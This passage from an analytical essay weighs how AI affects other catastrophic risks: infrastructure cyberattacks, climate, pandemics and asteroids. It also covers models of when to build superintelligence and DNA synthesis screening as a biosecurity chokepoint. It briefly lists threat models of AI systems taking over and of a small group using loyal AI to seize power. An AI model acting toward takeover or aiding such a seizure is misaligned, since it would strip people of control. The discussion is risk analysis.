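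*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test by the security company Frenos of whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets, and together they made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded only 18–32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36% of the time, and the best American open-weight model 5%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. It also sells security testing to the industries concerned.

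These results call for caution, because models that beat virologists on written tests barely helped beginners in the laboratory. But hacking is closer to a written test than laboratory work is, since an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, whereas growing a virus requires physical work.

The physical damage so far has been limited. In summer 2026, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions. In some towns, hackers altered the water pressure and officials advised people to boil their water. Around the same time, hackers backed by Iran reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, which did not affect the country's wider supply.

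AI may have had little to do with the water attacks. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, said in mid-August that there was no evidence of AI in them, and that most of the victims were small systems whose controllers were open to the internet with default or weak passwords. The American warning about AI-written scripts came two days later, but the agencies described that activity as likely reconnaissance for later attacks. There is better evidence of AI's role in a July campaign, in which attackers using teams of up to eight AI agents broke into government systems and at least seven energy companies and stole data and passwords.

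More cyberattacks would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Suppose hackers shut down 100 power stations in a year, for four days each. If the attacks came at random times, about one station would be down on an average day, and a national grid can cope with that. If all 100 shut down at once, much of the country could lose power. AI might make simultaneous attacks easier, because attackers can run many agents at once and many sites use the same controllers.

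AI probably has less influence over how long the damage lasts. A blackout lasting several days is dangerous, but one lasting several months would also stop water pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and payments. To cause a blackout that long, attackers would probably have to destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take manufacturers more than a year to replace. Utilities can reduce this danger by keeping spares and fitting safety devices that network commands cannot override.

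Water systems are mostly local, so a national failure would require a weakness shared by thousands of them. Finance is more centralized. Brett Leatherman, an assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, told reporters that he worries about trading and financial networks as well as water and power. The worst attack on finance would probably corrupt records, leaving banks unsure who owns what. But authorities can close markets while banks restore backups, and a financial crisis kills people mostly indirectly, through poverty or political collapse.

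The risk of a catastrophic cyberattack also depends on attackers' motives. The NCSC's chief executive attributes 75% of cyberattacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Hostile states presumably hold back from the most destructive attacks for fear of retaliation, and criminals who want a ransom need a victim able to pay. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals. An attempt to disable a whole country would therefore be most likely during a war, and including it under both war and AI would count the same risk twice.

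Defenders also use AI. The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture expects attackers to benefit more from it in the short term, because automated defences are immature. But in its annual review, described in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the centre expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they control the systems and can change them. Both assessments could be true. The centre also considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028, though such an attack could fall far short of a catastrophe.

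Small, poorly funded utilities may not benefit from better defences for years. Under the Biden administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Such a rule would protect utilities against hackers whether or not they use AI.

The evidence that AI amplifies a hazard is most direct for cyberattack, but cyberattack is also one of the hazards on the list least likely to kill millions of people by itself. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* does not include it among its six hazards.

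### Climate change

AI raises emissions by using electricity and lowers them if it makes other activities more efficient. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for roughly three-quarters of the increase, or about 390 terawatt-hours.

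Generating electricity releases a worldwide average of about 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the growth in AI would add about 170 million tonnes a year by 2030, and all data centres together would emit about 450 million. These amounts are about 0.5% and 1.2% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes the world's energy system emits each year. If coal supplied all the extra electricity for AI, the increase from AI would be about 1%.

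The possible savings are larger but much less certain. In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications, such as running buildings and factories more efficiently and predicting wind and solar output, could cut energy emissions by around 5% in 2035. It also warned that nothing yet ensured such adoption. Companies can also use AI to find and extract oil and gas, and people tend to use more energy services when efficiency makes them cheaper.

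Both effects are small compared with the warming scientists expect. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If data centres emitted 450 million tonnes a year for the next 75 years, they would add about 0.015°C. Saving 5% of today's emissions each year over the same period would prevent about 0.06°C. AI's electricity use could keep growing after 2030, but even ten times the data-centre emissions would add only about 0.15°C.

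By comparison, the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the same *World Energy Outlook*. Emissions may have peaked in 2025, and disrupted oil and gas supplies through the Strait of Hormuz are pushing countries to electrify faster. Yet the IEA's main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history, so a change of about 1% from AI is unlikely to matter much.

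AI can also help people adapt to a warmer climate. For instance, better weather forecasts give people more time to leave before a storm. This reduces the harm from warming without slowing the warming itself.

### Volcanoes, asteroids and natural pandemics

A supervolcano erupts when pressure builds up in a huge body of molten rock, and no AI system affects that process. AI might help scientists notice warning signs in satellite images and records of small earthquakes. An accurate warning would give people time to evacuate the surrounding region and governments time to build up food stocks. Most of the deaths would probably come from famine, because the eruption would put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight and damage harvests around the world for several years. AI could help distribute the stored food, but it could not make up for a shortage.

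Early detection matters more for asteroids, because people might be able to prevent the impact. On a simple straight-line calculation, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second would put it about 6,300 kilometres off its original course after 20 years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With two years' warning, the push would have to be ten times as strong. An AI system that picked out a faint asteroid in old telescope images could make deflection much easier. It would not help with an asteroid that no telescope had photographed, and astronomers have already found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

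Natural pandemics usually begin when a virus passes from an animal to a person. AI has little influence on how often that happens, but it may affect the response. If cases double every week, health officials who recognise an outbreak a week earlier face half as many cases when they start to respond. AI could help them spot an unusual cluster of illness if clinics test patients and report the results. It could also make the response worse by spreading falsehoods about vaccines.

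AI could therefore improve the response to a natural hazard or, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expected, weaken it. There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger for volcanoes and asteroids, because nobody has had to respond to a supereruption in modern times or to a large asteroid on course for the Earth.

### The hazards compared

In this table, severity means how destructive the event is before anyone responds to it.

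| Hazard | Does AI change the likelihood? | Does AI change the severity? | Does AI change the response? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes, attacks are more common | Perhaps, if many sites fail at once | Yes, faster detection and repair | Good for frequency, weak for catastrophe |
| Human-caused pandemic | Probably raises it, by a disputed amount | Perhaps, through design tools | Yes, could speed up vaccines | Moderate for beginners, weak for experts |
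| Nuclear war | Perhaps raises it | Perhaps, through escalation | Unclear, could give leaders more time or less | Weak |
| Climate change | Hardly, in either direction | Hardly, in either direction | Yes, better forecasts | Good for electricity use, weak for savings |
| Natural pandemic | No, or barely | No | Yes, for better or worse | Weak |
| Asteroid impact | Only by helping people deflect one | No | Yes, earlier detection | Weak |
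| Supervolcano | No | No | Somewhat, through warning and food planning | Weak |

AI is therefore "cross-cutting" in that it can affect the response to almost every hazard, but it substantially raises the likelihood of only some human-caused ones. Premise 2 is true if any effect counts, but false if it means that AI makes most of these catastrophes more likely.

How much this weakens the argument depends on which outcome one cares about. On Ord's estimates, natural hazards pose far less existential risk than engineered pandemics, so AI could affect most of the existential risk on the list while leaving the risk from half the hazards almost unchanged. Natural pandemics matter much more if one also counts disasters that kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and AI can do little to stop such pandemics from starting.

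## AI as protection against other catastrophes

Premise 3 is that AI done well could make other catastrophes less likely or less severe. In the strong version, a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything, solves the other risks. In the modest version, AI provides better tools for the people who already work on those risks, such as programs that spot outbreaks sooner. The strong version would be an excellent reason to put AI first, but nobody can test it yet. The modest version is already partly true, though its benefits would be much smaller.

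### Yudkowsky's case for facing AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, gave an early form of the strong version in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He compared AI with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines molecule by molecule, which might allow someone to make self-replicating weapons. He doubted that people could stop either technology altogether, but thought they might be able to speed one up or slow one down, so he asked which should come first.

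Yudkowsky preferred to face AI before nanotechnology, other things being equal. People who had built a safe superintelligence could use it to help with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help anyone make AI safe. It might even do harm by providing enormously powerful computers, which would make AI easier to build but not easier to build safely. He extended this preference to any dangerous technology that makes AI neither easier nor harder to build, since success with AI should help with nearly every other problem.

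An example with invented numbers shows how much the order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive could matter. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 10% chance, but a safe superintelligence would cut the nanotechnology risk to 1%. Humanity's chance of avoiding both catastrophes is then about 79% (0.80 × 0.99) if AI comes first and 72% (0.90 × 0.80) if nanotechnology does.

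This assumes that AI is equally dangerous whether it arrives before or after nanotechnology. If people could get AI first only by rushing its development, and rushing raised its risk from 20% to more than about 27%, the advantage of getting it first would disappear. Slowing nanotechnology down would also let AI arrive first, without the need to rush it.

### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more general way to think about timing in *Superintelligence* (2014), by distinguishing state risks from step risks. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular situation, and a step risk as one that comes from moving into a new one. An asteroid impact is a state risk, because it is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. The creation of the first superintelligence is perhaps the clearest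 step risk, because the danger comes with the transition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

People should therefore try to end a state risk as soon as they can. The best time to take a step risk depends on whether waiting makes the step safer.

The entry concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. That reason is not enough to show this, since a new technology can also create a lasting danger, or state risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the risk of nuclear war has lasted about 80 years since. If someone discovered an easy way to make a deadly pathogen, that would probably create a state risk too.

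### When a delay is worth it

Suppose that everything except superintelligence carries a combined existential risk of 0.2% a year. This is the background risk, and over ten years it adds up to 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2.0%. Delaying superintelligence by ten years therefore pays if it cuts the step risk by more than about two percentage points. More exactly, the aim is to maximise

chance of success = (1 − *b*)ᵀ × (1 − *s*)

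where *b* is the background risk per year, *T* is the number of years people wait, and *s* is the step risk when they finally build superintelligence. If the step risk starts at 20%, the delay has to cut it by only 1.6 points. The figure is below two because AI would have destroyed some of the futures that the background risk destroys during the wait.

A background risk of 0.2% a year is high. It comes to about 18% over a century, more than double what Ord's estimates imply for all risks except AI. But AI short of superintelligence might raise the background risk during a delay, by helping terrorists or making war more likely. The table shows how this changes the calculation for a ten-year delay.

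| Background risk per year | Risk over ten years | Cut in step risk needed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6 points |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.1 points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.5 points |

The best delay also depends on how fast AI gets safer. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining step risk each year, so it falls from 20% to 18%, then 16.2%, and so on. With a background risk of 0.2%, the best delay is about 22 years. By then the step risk is below 2%, and another year of delay would add more background risk than the research would remove from the step risk. With a background risk of 1%, the best delay is about eight years.

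The risk from a delay also depends on when it happens. Ten years of waiting might carry a 2.0% risk of catastrophe if governments halted AI development before AI had made the world much more dangerous, but 9.6% if they halted it just short of superintelligence, with dangerous systems already in wide use.

There is a good argument for the later pause, however. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He also warns that systems close to this level might spread bioweapons, make swarms of autonomous drones possible or help trigger a major war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short.

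His numbers count only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will otherwise die of age-related diseases that a superintelligence might cure. They are not estimates of how to minimise existential risk, a question that Bostrom says he left for future work in an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with a safe one. On those figures, building it immediately would raise life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. The assumed death rate of about 2.5% a year is more than 12 times the background risk used above, so waiting looks far worse. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the paper as a case for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

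### McAleese's comparison

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined existential risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could reasonably wait centuries to build superintelligence.

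But the transitions to other new technologies carry step risks too. McAleese adds up Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology, and gets a total risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. This is the best reason to hurry toward superintelligence, because a safe one could help humanity through those transitions.

Even so, 8% over a century averages only about 0.08% a year, so on these figures a year's delay removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds. The weak point is the estimate for alignment research, which McAleese calls very uncertain. If research stalled, or if another dangerous technology were about to arrive, hurrying might be better.

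Delaying superintelligence can also make its arrival more dangerous. If computers kept getting cheaper during a pause, more groups could afford to build a superintelligence when it ended, including some with no safety staff. A war during the pause might make governments more reckless. McAleese therefore favours differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This would let AI arrive before other dangerous technologies without reducing the time for alignment research, but it would require a lot of cooperation between countries.

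### Why rushing might not escape biological risk

Some people in the effective altruism movement reply that a rush to superintelligence would not save humanity from engineered pandemics, because AI would speed up biology long before it could stop such pandemics. Nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but general scientific progress may eventually show how, even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons. If AI packed a century of progress into ten years, the danger would arrive by 2036 instead of 2126, and governments would have much less time to prepare.

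To keep this dangerous period short, developers would have to move quickly from AI that can do biology to a superintelligence that can stop pandemics, which would leave little time to make the superintelligence safe. Another objection in the reply is that a superintelligence could eliminate the risk only by taking control of scientific research, and that humans would then no longer be in charge.

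The point about timing is persuasive, and it implies that the background risk in the calculation above would probably rise as superintelligence got closer, whichever policy people chose. The claim about control is too strong, because people could disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light and stockpile good protective equipment without controlling any scientist. Some risk would remain, but a superintelligence could be very valuable without eliminating every risk.

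### Making AI safe and building it fast

The strong version is a much better argument for making AI safe than for building superintelligence sooner, though people sometimes use it to argue for speed. If the step risk is 20% and the background risk is 0.2% a year, getting superintelligence five years earlier would improve humanity's chances by about 0.8 percentage points, as long as hurrying did not make it more dangerous. Cutting the step risk from 20% to 15% would improve them by five points. If the background risk were 1% a year, the gain from hurrying would be about four points, but a rush that raised the step risk from 20% to 25% would more than cancel it.

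McAleese reaches a similar conclusion and counts alignment research among the actions likely to help in many scenarios. Work on other existential risks is also likely to help, partly because it makes waiting safer. If vaccines and arms control halved a background risk of 0.2% a year, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 1.0% instead of 2.0%. Someone who accepts the strong version therefore has a reason to want nuclear and biological specialists to continue their work.

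### What would remain if AI were aligned

The strong version also assumes that people will be able to use an aligned superintelligence to deal with everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, disputes this. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but that institutions would not speed up as much. For example, if the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times faster, leaders would have had 31 hours to resolve it instead of 13 days.

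Besides AI systems taking over, the paper lists many challenges that people might still face:

- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals
- a small group using loyal AI systems to seize power
- a regime using AI to make its values permanent
- the rights and welfare of AI systems, if some of them are conscious
- a race to claim resources in space
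- competition that rewards whichever country or company takes the most risks
- AI-generated persuasion that damages public reasoning
- dangers that nobody has thought of yet

Alignment does not remove all of these risks. An AI system that does exactly what a would-be dictator wants is aligned with that person, and would make a coup easier.

One could still postpone work on most of the list until an aligned superintelligence can help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some problems, since there is less point in people searching for new drugs now if AI will soon do it far better. But other problems may arrive before superintelligence does. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later.

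Some opportunities also close early. Before anyone knows which country will lead, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Treaties take years to negotiate, and better advice might not speed this up much. Government purchasing and data rules may also prevent officials from using the best AI systems in a crisis.

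These are good reasons to doubt that alignment is all that matters. Most of the list is still about AI, so someone convinced by it might broaden their work on AI without moving to another field. New weapons are an exception. Forethought expects the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise for many years during such a period, and protection against pathogens would be useful well before any superintelligence could provide it.

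### Detecting outbreaks

The modest version of premise 3 depends on much more ordinary systems, and we can already check some of the results. The best evidence is on outbreak detection. Etien Luc Koua of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Africa says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that epidemic intelligence has cut the time it takes to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Epidemic intelligence means collecting and checking signs of disease from many sources, and AI is only one part of it, so AI probably accounts for only some of the five days saved.

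If cases in an outbreak double every three days, health officials who start responding five days earlier face nearly 70% fewer cases.

In October 2026, WHO (2026) set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours. Its plan includes using AI to identify threats, more genetic sequencing, and better sharing of health data, according to allAfrica's *WHO Launches 5-Year Strategy for Faster Health Threat Detection* (2026). The WHO centre responsible has worked with 160 member states, but WHO says success will depend on sustained investment and international partnerships.

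AI can also save time for people who read outbreak reports. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes exploratory research which found that AI can gather scattered information faster than manual review. As the title suggests, the centre thinks health agencies should not rely on such tools without human oversight.

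Wastewater is another source of early warning, because infected people shed viruses into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas describes an AI system that can detect a new virus variant from as few as two to five wastewater samples. Earlier methods required the variant's genetic make-up in advance, so they usually found a new variant only after it had begun to spread widely.

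Much of the benefit of wastewater testing does not depend on AI, however. AI may get more information out of each sample, but people still have to collect the samples. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System*, a study of the COVID-19 virus in 281 US counties, found that wastewater revealed outbreaks four to six days before case counts did, though it gave hardly any warning of when the outbreaks would peak. The sequencing project Lungfish (2026) found measles in the wastewater of two states before doctors had reported any cases there.

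None of this reduces risk unless local laboratories do the testing, governments share the results, and health departments act on them. In the measles example, officials used the warning to encourage vaccination. But a Belfer Center report calls outbreak detection in the United States "too reactive". The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI its sixteenth technology priority and urged the country to invest in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics. A country that makes these investments still depends on others, because an outbreak in a place without surveillance can cross borders before anyone notices it.

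Early detection is one of the more useful ways AI can help against natural pandemics, and it also helps against engineered ones. It would help less against an attacker who released a pathogen in many cities at once.

### Designing vaccines

AI could also speed up vaccine design, but design is often a small part of the time it takes to get a vaccine authorised. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after the company had tested it and begun large-scale manufacture, so instant design would have saved only a few days out of about eleven months.

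AI might matter more when scientists do not know what a vaccine should target, as with HIV, or when they want one vaccine to protect against a whole family of viruses. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* says that AI could transform vaccine development but could also raise the risk of accidents and misuse. It does not quantify either effect. A committee of the US National Academies has been asked to identify where AI could improve vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures against natural threats and deliberate threats that involve AI.

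Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would quickly save many lives through medicine, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach people worldwide. How soon the next vaccine protects people will therefore depend heavily on regulators, on manufacturers with spare capacity, on governments willing to pay for that capacity before they need it, and on whether the public accepts the vaccine.

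### Treaties, forecasts and cyber defence

The case for AI in treaty verification is still mostly theoretical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that all major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody developed biological weapons, but that an agreement not to develop them is very hard to verify. AI might be able to inspect a laboratory's records and reveal only whether the laboratory had broken the rules. AI negotiators could also compare two countries' secrets, report the deal they reached, and forget everything else.

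Every country in the treaty would have to accept such a system and trust that nobody had tampered with it. A country that was cheating would have a reason to refuse. Verification can also be risky. Software that counts mobile missile launchers in satellite images could help enforce an arms control agreement, but it could also help an enemy find and destroy the launchers.

Forethought also hopes that AI forecasters will earn leaders' trust by building a record of accurate predictions. That is hard to do for rare disasters. Suppose one system puts the risk of nuclear war at 0.2% a year and another puts it at 1%. The first implies a 98% chance of ten years without a nuclear war and the second a 90% chance, so ten such years would be little evidence of which was right. A good record on everyday questions is only weak evidence that a system can judge the risk of rare disasters.

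AI advice also helps only if leaders listen to it. According to the paper, officials often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology, and they might choose AI advice the same way. There is some evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs if they are willing to talk to it. In an experiment the paper cites, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

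AI is already good at finding software flaws, which helps defenders only if someone fixes them. The software's maker has to write the fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview could give large technology companies time to fix their products before attackers have a similar model, but the restrictions do much less for a small water utility that never installs the fixes.

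Incomplete adoption is less of a problem for repairs to power systems than for a treaty. Each power company that repairs its systems makes a nationwide blackout harder to cause, even if others do nothing, whereas one country that secretly keeps a biological weapon can defeat the purpose of a ban.

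## Whether a large effect makes AI the best place to work

Air travel spreads epidemics much faster than ships did, but epidemiologists can prevent more harm with the same effort by working on vaccines, testing and quarantine than by working on aircraft. Whether AI is different depends on premises 4 and 5.

Premise 4 says that work on AI can change its effect on other hazards. This is true for at least some of them, since a company can train a model to refuse requests about dangerous pathogens. Premise 5 is harder to establish, because it says that such work achieves more per unit of effort than work on the hazards themselves. It is a claim about leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work at one point reduces total risk:

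leverage = (risk the work can reach × share of that risk it removes) ÷ cost

Evidence that AI raises a hazard's risk bears only on how much risk AI work can reach.

### What AI work reaches

"Work on AI" includes projects that address very different risks. In the illustrative figures used earlier to explain Ord's measure, AI contributes about 6 percentage points of risk: 3 of direct AI risk, 2 of pandemic risk and 1 of nuclear risk.

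| Kind of work | Direct AI risk (3 points) | Pandemic risk due to AI (2 points) | Nuclear risk due to AI (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Main target | Slightly | Slightly |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Hardly | Main target | No |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Yes, for closed models | Hardly |
| Government oversight of frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers military use |

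Alignment research helps a little with other hazards, because a model that reliably does what its developer intends will also refuse more reliably when the developer wants it to. But someone still has to decide what the model should refuse. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should treat "capability control" as a separate goal from alignment. Capability control means hard limits on what a model will do, which should hold even when a user tries to get around them. Developers can impose these limits by choosing the training data, altering the trained model, or checking its inputs, outputs and actions during use. These methods fail in different ways, so the paper recommends combining them.

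These methods also differ in how many hazards they cover. Removing virology papers from the training data does nothing about cyberattacks. A team that watches accounts for signs of misuse can look for hackers as well as bioterrorists, though it needs specialists who can recognise both.

All of an AI company's other safeguards depend on protecting its model's weights, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* warns that criminals could steal weights and publish them. It also argues that even a safety-focused company should not adopt the strictest security alone, partly because less careful companies are pushing it to move fast. Security also doesn't help when a developer publishes the weights itself.

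Government oversight of the most capable models could in principle reach all 6 points, but existing US oversight is narrower. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to decide which models need special treatment by testing their cyber capabilities, and the government's testing agreements with AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Neither covers whether a general should trust an AI system during a missile alert, which depends on the armed forces that buy and use the system. The Federation of American Scientists accordingly treats nuclear-related AI as a matter of how institutions deploy it, and addresses it separately from its recommendations on the models themselves.

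An organisation that cites all 6 points to justify its priorities but does only alignment research is working on about half of them.

### Safeguards inside and outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the effort to prevent misuse is misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment is malicious, but the model that wrote the email had no access to it. A model that must never write a phishing email would have to refuse to write any emails.

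They make the same argument about biology. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to ensure that it never helped a bioterrorist. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation, because a user could ask it for accurate summaries of the news and add misleading context afterwards.

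They conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use the model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They still consider testing models useful, mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

If this is right, it counts against premise 5 for misuse, since email providers, DNA suppliers and hospitals would run many of the best defences. It has much less bearing on direct AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to other failures. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

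Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law and policy, replied within a few weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with a number of their points but thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the wider system or the setting in which people use it. Finding the best place takes care, and he considers blanket statements that rule out either kind of intervention unhelpful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many criticisms of model-centred policy compelling but does not try to settle the dispute. According to the paper, people lack a good way to compare the places where they could intervene.

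O'Keefe seems right, and an example that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss helps show why. A model has no way to check whether the person in an intimate image has consented, but they accept that refusing to make any such images can be worthwhile, because people lose much less from that refusal than they would if the model refused to write emails. The same reasoning applies to biology. If a public model refuses detailed questions about dangerous viruses, it inconveniences a small number of researchers. The company can check who they are, which supplies some of the context the model lacks, and give them a less restricted version. Anthropic does roughly this with Fable and Mythos.

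Events since 2024 have partly contradicted Narayanan and Kapoor. They pointed out that information about pathogens was already on the internet, but in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as beginners with only the internet. AI agents also now carry out much of a cyberattack, so the company running the agent can see far more of the attack than it could from a single email. But Britain's cyber agency thinks standard security practice, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, would stop nearly all of these attacks.

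They also argue that misuse is easier to detect afterwards than to prevent one question at a time, because an account's whole history contains more evidence than any single request. Detecting misuse this way is work at an AI company, though not on the model itself. Their argument is therefore partly compatible with an AI focus if "AI work" includes monitoring and checking customers, but it fits poorly with a focus on making the model itself impossible to misuse.

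### Chokepoints outside AI

A chokepoint is a step that most routes to a catastrophe require and that people can block. For engineered pandemics, the best-known candidate is the step where a laboratory orders synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can screen the order by checking the sequence against known dangerous ones and verifying the customer's identity.

The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" in the steps leading to a biological attack. Staff at the non-profit Sentinel Bio, who wrote it, spent several months with research partners assessing more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They prefer DNA because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, an order reveals much more about the customer's intentions than a box of pipettes does, and the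 market is concentrated. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in China, the United States or the European Union. Sentinel Bio has its own DNA security programme, so its staff have a stake in the answer, but they give reasons that others can check.

DNA screening could deter attackers even if some suppliers do not screen, as long as attackers cannot tell which ones those are and a suspicious order leads to an investigation. The institute compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

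A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, screening stops 90% of dangerous orders, and the authorities have a 50% chance of catching the attacker after each blocked order. An attacker who isn't caught tries again.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |

If nobody investigated blocked orders, the attacker would eventually succeed in every row. In the institute's more detailed model, patchy screening also achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen. The institute's target is over 80% by 2030.

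Voluntary screening has not reached that level in two decades. On 5 November 2026 the US government published a policy requiring federally funded life-sciences researchers to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded buyers, it takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later administration could revise it. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further.

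*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The Institute for Progress found at least one German company that had already bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

Screening also seems cheap relative to its benefits. The institute cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening would bring the UK £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The net benefit would be £150 million a year, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits depend on an estimate of how many pandemics screening would prevent, so the ratio is much less certain than it looks.

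Heads of leading AI companies and people sceptical of AI are among the signatories of a June 2026 open letter asking US lawmakers to make screening mandatory. The letter says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI" (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). AI companies may also favour screening because somebody else has to run it, but the remark is true, since screening would stop a skilled biologist who had never used a chatbot.

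*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that controlling a physical step in an attack has an advantage over safeguards in models, because it probably depends much less on how capable AI becomes or whether developers publish their models. This holds as long as an attack still requires something visible and takes long enough for someone to intervene. If people could one day make a pathogen quickly from ordinary materials, there would be no such step left to control, and governments might turn to intrusive surveillance.

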